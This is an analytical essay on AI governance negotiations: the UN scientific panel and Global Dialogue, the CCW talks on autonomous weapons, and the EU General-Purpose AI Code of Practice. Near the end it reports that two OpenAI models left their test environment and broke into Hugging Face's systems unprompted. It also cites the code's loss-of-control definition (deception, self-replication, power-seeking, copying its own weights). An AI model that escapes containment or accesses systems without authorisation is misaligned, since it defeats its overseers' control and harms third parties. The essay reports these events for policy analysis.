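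The adopted resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), differs from the July text mainly in its provisions on nominations and negotiations. It restores "due consideration" for governments' nominations, a phrase the fourth revision had dropped. It also replaces "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" with "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings". The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will run these consultations.

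The right column of the table shows that, in five months, this provision went from nothing to a declaration, a chapter, a resolution, a declaration again and finally "common understandings". Some of the pressure against a negotiated text came from organizations outside government. ICC wanted the Dialogue to exchange good practice instead of being "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Global Partners Digital, a human rights group with quite different aims, also advised against outcomes that only states negotiate, because it feared states would dominate.

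The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should mistake this for giving up its priorities.

### Why states agreed to reports

A duty to reduce risk would have forced governments to agree on which models are dangerous, who tests them and what a state must do if a company refuses to cooperate. Governments can vote for a panel without agreeing on these questions. The panel also costs little, since the Secretary-General supports it within existing resources and other money comes from voluntary contributions. It also offered something to states with little interest in catastrophic risk, because its members must be geographically balanced and its work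 must inform efforts to build developing countries' capacity.

No version of either text contained a duty to test or restrain AI, so the drafts contain no record of states rejecting one. But even the reporting role shrank, as drafters dropped early warnings from the Compact in 2024 and from the plans for the panel in 2025. An early warning is only a report, but a government that has received one has less excuse for doing nothing.

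Leaving safety to a reporting body postpones obligations, because no duty applies in the meantime, but the panel does protect the description of the danger. The resolution requires the panel to present its report and to hear states' views in the Assembly up to twice a year, but gives governments no right to approve the wording. A state that would have insisted on deleting "loss of control" from a resolution therefore cannot delete it from the panel's report. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

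This protection has limits. The Assembly appoints the members for only three years, and it may reconsider the terms of both the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Experts' wording is also not automatically included in agreed texts, as the treatment of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi showed.

### Geneva, July 2026

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. Guterres called the panel "fully independent" when he sent the 40 names to the Assembly, according to *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The Assembly appointed all 40. The panel wrote its first report in three months and presented it at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva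 on 6 and 7 July 2026.

A UN News report before the meeting, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), asked whether AI could benefit humanity without causing catastrophic harm. The speakers quoted afterwards talked mostly about other dangers. In Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), Guterres puts the safety of children first, and the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, talks about sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Xinhua is China's state news agency, which may have influenced its choice of quotations. Xinhua also reports that the panel assessed AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

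In *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a longer report for the same agency, Wang and Chen (2026) describe a presentation by Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Song said that unequal access to infrastructure and advanced models had left developing countries short of the skills to evaluate systems, audit their safety and set standards. This shortage affects safety as well as development, because a government that cannot test a model has to trust its seller.

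According to Xinhua, the Dialogue "called for" an inclusive system of AI governance. But the resolution did not provide for a negotiated text in Geneva. It prescribed a summary drafted by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, whom the Assembly's president appoints. The co-chairs record the discussion on their own authority, so the summary does not need consensus and no state can block a sentence in it.

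The first revision would have required the co-chairs to consult member states and others on the summary. Later versions dropped that requirement, which gave the co-chairs more freedom. They could report that several delegations warned of AI escaping human control even if one large state thought the subject absurd. In a negotiated text, that state could demand the sentence's removal. But a government can ignore a summary it never agreed to, and co-chairs who want to avoid a quarrel may leave the sentence out anyway.

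The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must take the earlier summaries into account when they consult states on the common understandings. Those who want a danger addressed in 2027 can cite the summary of the Geneva meeting if it mentions that danger, but will have to raise it anew if it does not.

### Calls for a binding convention

According to CSIS, the advisory body that first recommended the panel, in September 2024, expected the policy dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust". In September 2026, Singapore went further and called for a binding convention.

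Neither the Compact nor the 2025 resolution contains a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. States would not keep even a promise to negotiate a non-binding "declaration", which is a bad sign for a binding text. In New Delhi, the United States had already rejected global governance of AI, and Brookings' briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart.

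Supporters could start treaty talks without every state's consent, because the Assembly can open them by majority vote. It did so in 2019 for the cybercrime convention, despite opposition from the United States and the European Union. A majority could also explicitly include loss of control and mass-casualty weapons in the mandate for the talks, so that nobody could later rule those subjects out of order. But if the United States and China stayed out, the convention would have the same gap as a coalition of the willing.

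## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss military uses of AI outside the UN's new scientific panel, which is not allowed to study them. Diplomats in Geneva have talked for more than ten years about autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In September 2026 they agreed on a set of provisions for these weapons, and in November they agreed to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. Both times, a few states got the text weakened behind closed doors on the final night.

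The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with five protocols, each on a type of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the current talks to 2016, when the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject.

In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The elements are draft provisions for a possible later agreement. Because the mandate left that agreement's legal nature open, states that oppose a treaty could work on the wording without accepting that it would become law.

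### The chair's rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. At its second session in 2024 he proposed a rolling text that combined states' proposals, and the group worked on it for the rest of the mandate. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years, and the chair held many informal consultations in between, some of them open to campaigners and other observers. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January at which the chair took observers through his team's latest changes to the text.

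The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the package rule, which let any state reopen provisionally agreed wording until the last day.

In March 2026, Pakistan and Belgium raised the danger that seeking consensus would strip the group's report of its content, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that month's session. Pakistan's delegate recalled the group's 2023 meeting, where delegates sat until one or two in the morning asking each other "Can you live with it?" and deleted almost everything from the report. Belgium feared another "deleting through consensus spree" and wanted a report that would preserve the rolling text without requiring every delegation to endorse every word. Pakistan and Austria leaned towards putting the text's elements in an annex, as the group had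 done with an earlier set of guiding principles. The chair eventually put them in the report's conclusions, where each sentence needed everyone's consent.

The UN's transcripts are the best public evidence of what delegates said in these meetings, but speech-recognition software produces them and the UN does not treat them as official records. The software spells the chair's name in at least six ways and sometimes turns "para" into "power". For some speeches, it transcribed an interpreter rather than the delegate. The transcripts are reliable enough to show who supported what, but less reliable for exact wording.

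### From December to the final report

After the March session, the chair issued one more rolling text on 5 June. On 7 July he issued a draft final report that contained the elements. He circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September, the fourth day of the five-day final session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists all these versions. The group adopted the report the night after the fifth day.

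The table follows six subjects through the versions. The entries for the July draft come from comments by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war. The entries for 3 September come from the chair's presentation and from accounts of what delegations deleted afterwards.

| Subject | 18 December 2025 | 7 July 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
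| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | None of the four words; states should ensure that people understand a system's capabilities and limits | Paragraph 39(c) requires all four | Chair keeps the disputed terms and adds clarification | All four gone |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | No change reported | Still there on the last day | Gone |
| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures "must be taken into account" at both stages | No change reported | No change reported | References gone |
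| Human review of targets | A human assesses legal obligations, especially on the effects of choosing and attacking targets | No change reported | Review of targets before an attack still there on the last day | Gone |
| Human judgement and control | Needed, with five practical measures | Needed, with four measures | Needed; chair rewrites the paragraphs and sends them to informal talks | Still needed, but with some practical measures missing |
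| Law that applies | "International law, in particular" humanitarian law | No change reported | No change reported | Humanitarian law only |

The four words in the first row mean that a weapon should behave as its users expect, do so consistently, and leave enough information for people to find out why it attacked something and who was responsible. The words were not in the December text, but the chair had added them by July. Dropping them from the final report undid that recent gain and returned the text roughly to where it had stood nine months earlier. The final report still contains a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

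Humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight, applies only in armed conflict, so the change in the last row matters most for police forces and border guards. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that weapons designed to target people could spread to law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, the final report covers only humanitarian law. The chair later described the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly wider but would still leave out most policing.

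Press accounts of the fourth row may overstate what delegations deleted. A weapon that needed human approval for every target before each attack would not be autonomous under the group's working definition. The closest sentence in the December text requires only that a human assess the legal obligations. The wording may have become stronger by September, but it probably never required a human to approve each strike.

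In the fifth row, the December text refers to "human judgement and control", but in the September transcripts the chair, the United States and Türkiye all say "control and human judgement". If the report uses that order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", and a state could argue that software may exercise some of the control. Italy's delegate, welcoming the result, said that control could be exercised "directly or indirectly".

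### What the chair cut himself

The chair made some of the cuts before the last night. The December text would have allowed autonomous weapons to target only "military objects". The ICRC reads this as covering things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, but not, for example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. By July the chair had dropped the restriction, in a draft written between sessions after private consultations. The ICRC's paper doesn't name any state that had asked for the change.

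His best-documented cut is paragraph 34 of the July draft. Austria's delegate described it as dealing with manufacturing, so it appears to be the December provision under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The provision would have let states keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but required them to destroy those weapons afterwards. The ICRC had listed the paragraph among the prohibitions it said the group had to retain.

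The chair removed the whole paragraph on 3 September, according to that day's transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, and that he thought "should" would risk "watering down existing obligations". He suggested that the paragraph might return in negotiations on a future instrument.

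This reasoning is defensible, because if the law already forbids a state from acquiring a weapon it could never lawfully use, a sentence with "should" would make that duty look optional, while omitting the sentence would leave the law unchanged. But the chair did not explain why the sentence could not use "must", as the neighbouring prohibitions do. Perhaps some states denied that existing law forbids the manufacture of such weapons as well as their use.

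He treated the other disputed terms differently. He acknowledged that some delegations did not see the terms in paragraph 39, almost certainly predictability and the other three words, as agreed terms of humanitarian law. But many others valued the paragraph, so he kept it and added explanations of what the terms required.

Most of the delegations that spoke that day were willing to accept the result. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss of paragraph 34, but none insisted on restoring it. Switzerland called the text a possible "landing zone" and the minimum it needed, and Brazil said any further dilution would be "untenable". Russia welcomed "another step in the right direction" but asked for more time on the new passages. The American delegate praised the text's overall balance and called the remaining work on its presentation of the law "really a technical exercise".

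Judging by these speeches, the group was a few adjustments away from agreement. The speeches were a poor guide to what followed.

### The last night in September

On the afternoon of Friday 4 September, the chair opened a short public meeting to put some understandings on the record before the final bargaining. The most important concerned paragraph 25, which describes an autonomous weapon and on which all the other provisions depend. He said that the description was based on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under those proposals, a government could have avoided the rules by declaring that its drone's main job was surveillance.

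A chair can protect the meaning of a sentence by reading an understanding into the record, without asking delegations to agree to more text. But the understanding carries less weight than the text, and in this case the official record matters more because the recording is incomplete. The United Nations notes that it made its transcript from three hours and 14 minutes of audio, which it has since shortened to nine minutes. The speeches in the transcript would take about nine minutes to deliver, so the removed audio may have been recorded while delegates were waiting.

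Türkiye then set out its conditions for joining consensus. It understood every "must" in the text as referring to duties each state already had, and noted that it had not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, one of the main treaties on the conduct of war. It also repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The chair suspended the meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the parties to return at 19:30. By diplomatic convention, a meeting with a stopped clock is treated as still taking place on the same day. The chair later reported that the group had adopted its report on 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

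The only detailed public account of the closed talks comes from *The Washington Post*, which relied on three people familiar with the discussions and on documents. According to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, the reference to ethics and the human review of targets. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries sent. Xinhua, relaying the same investigation, adds that the edits came so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

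Human Rights Watch independently names Russia and the United States, but writes that "certain states, including" those two insisted on changes, so others may have done so too. It lists explainability, traceability, design and development, and the wider reference to international law as further deletions. It does not date each deletion, so delegations may have made some of them earlier in the week. A week later, Austria told a preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced many changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The American and Russian governments and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

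Together, these accounts make it very likely that the two governments were responsible for the last cuts. They do not show which of the two asked for each deletion, what anyone received in return, or why the others gave in. Switzerland and Brazil had warned against this kind of dilution the day before. But if they had refused to adopt the report, the group would have ended its three-year mandate with nothing, and a report with gaps at least gave them a text to cite in November.

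By then 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, had publicly supported negotiations based on the group's text. Automated Decision Research notes that their support referred to the versions under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. A majority of the parties had therefore supported negotiations on a text that the group cut heavily within a week. Under the usual two-thirds rule for treaty conferences, supporters would have needed 86 votes if all the parties had taken part, so they might have lost a vote.

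### Whether existing law is enough

At the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said openly that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans, and it believed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose the form of control.

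The United States has a more lawyerly objection. Its delegate wanted any sentence that states a legal rule to do so accurately, and any sentence that goes further to make this clear. He also pointed out that states belong to different treaties. These are fair concerns. "Predictable" and "reliable" are not tests in the main rules on attack, which require fighters to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A report that mixed legal rules with recommendations could lead a court or a rival to treat a recommendation as law.

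But this objection is a better reason to change the verb than to delete the language on predictability and reliability. In December, the section on testing, training and bias already listed things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Delegations could have moved the language into such a list to make clear that it was not existing law. The group was also supposed to write elements of a possible new instrument, which would naturally go beyond existing law.

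Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules assume a human decides. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will attack cannot judge whether the attack is proportionate. Belgium's delegate made a practical version of this argument in March. Military commanders want predictable weapons and a clear framework, he said, because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong, and manufacturers want guidance for the same reason.

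Domestic policy makes the American position in Geneva harder to interpret. Xinhua reports that a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva, including reliance on human judgement. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but it had not published a new version by late September. The delegation may have wanted to avoid committing the country to rules that Washington was about to change. It may equally have accepted the rules as domestic policy and opposed only an international version that others could cite against the United States.

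### The clauses about control

The December text has no catastrophic-risk provision, and nobody has reported one in the later versions. The convention covers conventional weapons, so a clause on nuclear command or engineered pathogens would have been outside its scope. But two of the text's practical measures for human control address, on a small scale, the worry that people could lose control of advanced AI. Under the first, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Under the second, they should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

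The first of these measures seems to have survived until the last afternoon. On 3 September the chair described only small, stylistic changes to what was probably the same sub-paragraph. The next day, Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) still allowed autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. A week later, France said the report lacked several elements, including limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters. If the interpreter and the software rendered the French delegate correctly, delegations removed the clause or most of its substance during the final night.

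This is the closest thing in the Geneva record to a loss-of-control clause, and its disappearance is discouraging. One might have expected every state to accept it, since no army wants a weapon that rewrites its own orders. The United States later said that the group had not agreed on a related question, when and how states should review modified weapons, because it lacked time. Lack of time may also explain why the text on mission parameters disappeared. France, which had supported that text, also wanted experts to discuss the missing points in more depth.

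Still, these cuts are weak evidence of how the same governments would treat a clause on, for example, an AI system that escapes its developer's control. China, Russia and the United States see autonomous weapons as a military advantage, and any rule on them restricts weapons they are already building for use against each other. A system beyond anyone's control would benefit none of them, so they could resist rules on autonomous weapons and still accept rules on loss of control.

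The vocabulary is a more serious problem. A rule on dangerous AI would have to refer to testing, predictability, human control and the ability to shut a system down. In Geneva, states that did not want outsiders judging their weapons removed some of those terms. They would have a similar reason to resist such terms in any agreement that let others inspect their most advanced models, especially if their armed forces used those models.

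### The Review Conference

The group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Before the conference, states disagreed mainly over a negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*, reports that 50 states called for a strict mandate on 22 October. Under a plan led by Ireland, an expert group would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed such a timetable.

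Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference on Monday. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes this to a dispute over the rights of observers. By the middle of the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the screen. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan. But his account of the successive drafts is specific, and its end point matches what other outlets reported.

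| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The operative parts in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
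| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The majority first gave up the text's commitment to a treaty, and by two in the morning it was defending only the verb and a description of the content. Russia reportedly objected to both. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" closely follows the convention's full title, which refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Russia had accepted those words for mines and incendiary weapons decades earlier, but here they would have implied that the new instrument must ban or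 limit something.

Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Such a claim puts a delegation in a strong position, whether or not it is true. Other states cannot bargain with someone who has no authority to accept a deal, so they can only lower their own demands until the text falls within that delegation's instructions. In the worked example of five states, the other four lowered the number towards E's limit in several steps, with no reported concession in return.

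Løvold also blames the United States in his title, but the objections he describes from the final hours are all Russian. The legal news service Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, so it may not have needed to object while Russia was doing so. In September the United States had also asked for a mandate of several years with time for detailed legal and technical work, and it got the length it wanted.

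According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The adopted mandate covers 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the result becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

### Half full or half empty

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). She conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement within reach by the end of 2026. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate.

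Campaigners saw mostly delay. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The two mandates give Nakamitsu some support. From 2024 to 2026 the group could only formulate "elements of an instrument", and from 2027 it is to elaborate the instrument itself. The old verbs, "consider and formulate", were in the brackets on Thursday evening, and the majority kept them out. The group also starts with more agreed text than it had in 2023. The September report describes what an autonomous weapon is, which states had been unable to agree on for a decade. It also contains prohibitions on using weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a requirement for legal reviews, and provisions on accountability.

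However, the majority failed to remove the consensus rule that had weakened both texts. The new mandate keeps it, so Russia, the United States or any other party can reject a sentence in 2028 as easily as in 2026, and can then refuse to make the remaining text binding. The missing safeguards will also be harder to add than before September, because states that want predictability or a ban on manufacture in the instrument will have to propose them as additions to an agreed report.

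The majority could have refused the weak mandate. Panama had said in September that another round of discussions might not be worth the cost, and proposed at most five days of meetings if the parties merely repeated the old mandate. But South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the subject to another forum, as did India and South Korea. Japan stressed the value of a body that included the major military powers. These states preferred a vague mandate to having no talks in Geneva.

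Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now pursue rules elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. Russia refused a word at 3:30 in the morning, and states that stay in the Geneva talks will have until 2028 to persuade it to accept that word.

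## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

AI developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is not a treaty, to show that they comply with EU law. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. No government or company could hold up the text by refusing a word, as a single delegation could in Geneva. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four dangers, including mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, which the summit declarations had stopped mentioning by February 2025.

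### The law behind the code

The code explains how to carry out duties already set by the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes Article 55 of the Act, which applies to companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These companies must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the models secure.

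Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* states the drafters' assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

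Signing is voluntary, and a signature is not conclusive proof of compliance. But companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that such companies may face heightened scrutiny.

### Who held the pen

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these parts of the Act, chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office looked for expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and a balance of gender and geography. Nine of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

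The chairs received 427 submissions before they wrote anything and 354 on the first draft. They held workshops with AI companies and met representatives of member states and of the European Parliament. They had to consult all these people but did not need their agreement. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) notes that the final version needed approval from the Commission and the member states. They could have rejected the whole code, but no single government could delete a sentence. The Commission's AI Office gave the chairs legal advice throughout, so the Commission may have influenced the wording in ways that the drafts do not show.

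Unlike most chairs in the earlier cases, the code's chairs put boxes in the second draft explaining what they had changed and what kind of participant had asked for it. These boxes are better evidence of why the text changed than a comparison of drafts, though they don't name individual companies.

### Six compulsory risks become four

The table compares the first two drafts with the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

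| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Cyber attack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Five: automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | Four: cyber attack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
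| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Required, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or the company cannot find a qualified tester |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
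| Near misses | Companies report them | Companies are "encouraged" to report them | Companies include them in reports on related serious incidents |

The catastrophic-risk provisions became more detailed with each version. The first draft had one line on loss of control, which concerned powerful autonomous models. The final text defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking. It no longer lists automated AI research separately, but the definition of loss of control still covers models that create or improve other AI systems. The weapons clause now covers accidents as well as attacks.

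The third draft, of 11 March 2025, took discrimination off the compulsory list of risks and made it optional. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, criticised the change, pointing out that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights and that one of the Act's recitals (its introductory explanations) names discrimination and privacy. Members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act also protested to the Commission that month.

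The final text does not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but it includes non-discrimination and privacy among examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they look for further systemic risks. A company must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. This wording is firmer than an optional list, and the protests may have helped bring it about.

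The chairs could defend the change by citing the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Only a very capable model could help design a pathogen, while even a crude one can discriminate against job applicants. The requirement is a weaker reason for keeping manipulation on the list, because crude models can also produce election propaganda in large volumes.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, had objected to the choice of risks on the list since the first draft, but it did not want a longer one. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it argued that companies should be able to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

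### Outside testing and incident reports

Companies fought hardest over external testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft went beyond the Act on this point. Recital 114 of the Act mentions both internal testing and independent external testing, so companies could argue that it let them choose.

The second draft records their objections. They said that few testers were qualified, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that they feared it would become a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted stricter testing than the first draft had proposed. The chairs limited the duty to two situations, shown in the table, and wrote that companies were free to disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

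Companies' fear of needing official approval led to another change. Under the first draft, they would have sent the AI Office a safety report before deciding to release a model. The second draft made the report due only at release, and the chairs said they did this to address the companies' concern. A third change fits the same pattern, although no note explains it. Under the first draft, companies were expected to say when their decisions would "require authorisation" from outsiders such as the AI Office. In the final version, they only describe whether and how outsiders have input.

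The March draft moved further towards the companies' position. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft removed the code's performance indicators and narrowed third-party evaluations. Industry bodies were still unhappy and called the outside risk assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission that spring to argue against the code.

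The duty was nevertheless stronger after the last round than it had been in December. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) noted that the chairs had kept it despite earlier talk of removing it. To use the "similarly safe" exemption, a company must show that its model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a reference model already judged safe, allowing for a margin of error, and that no known difference makes it materially riskier. A company that finds no tester must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

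The American letter therefore had no visible effect on this duty, though it may have affected other parts of the code. The companies did make a lasting gain, because the final duty covers only tests of the model, while the first draft had also suggested that outside experts might review a company's safety plans and reports.

Incident reporting became stricter, except for near misses. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, including violations of fundamental rights. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of secure storage, so companies must report this form of loss of control even if nobody gets hurt.

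The chairs removed the separate duty on near misses in December. They attribute the change to a contradiction between two passages of the first draft and do not mention pressure from companies on this point.

The code sets no threshold at which a company must stop. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as the 16 companies in Seoul promised to do. But the signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and the Office can compare the company's actions with its criteria.

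### Signatures and the first months of enforcement

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing by the end of July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a page by a participant in the working groups. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so at least one developer found the copyright and transparency rules harder to accept than those on catastrophic risk.

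The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, but must wait until 2027 for models already on sale a year earlier. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened a whistleblower channel, as the code's chairs had recommended when they finished it.

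A serious incident had already happened by then. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems without being instructed to. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

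The code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks, including those during a model's development. Benifei's complaint suggests that the reporting system did not give European lawmakers an early warning. It does not prove that OpenAI missed the deadline, because the deadline depends on when the company realised what had happened, and a member of Parliament would not necessarily see a confidential report to the AI Office.

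In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which cover the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies have changed since. They also cover reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own means of checking.

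The meaning of some commitments is unsettled. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk among their staff, more than a year after companies had committed to do so.

### Did the chairs save the clauses on catastrophic risk?

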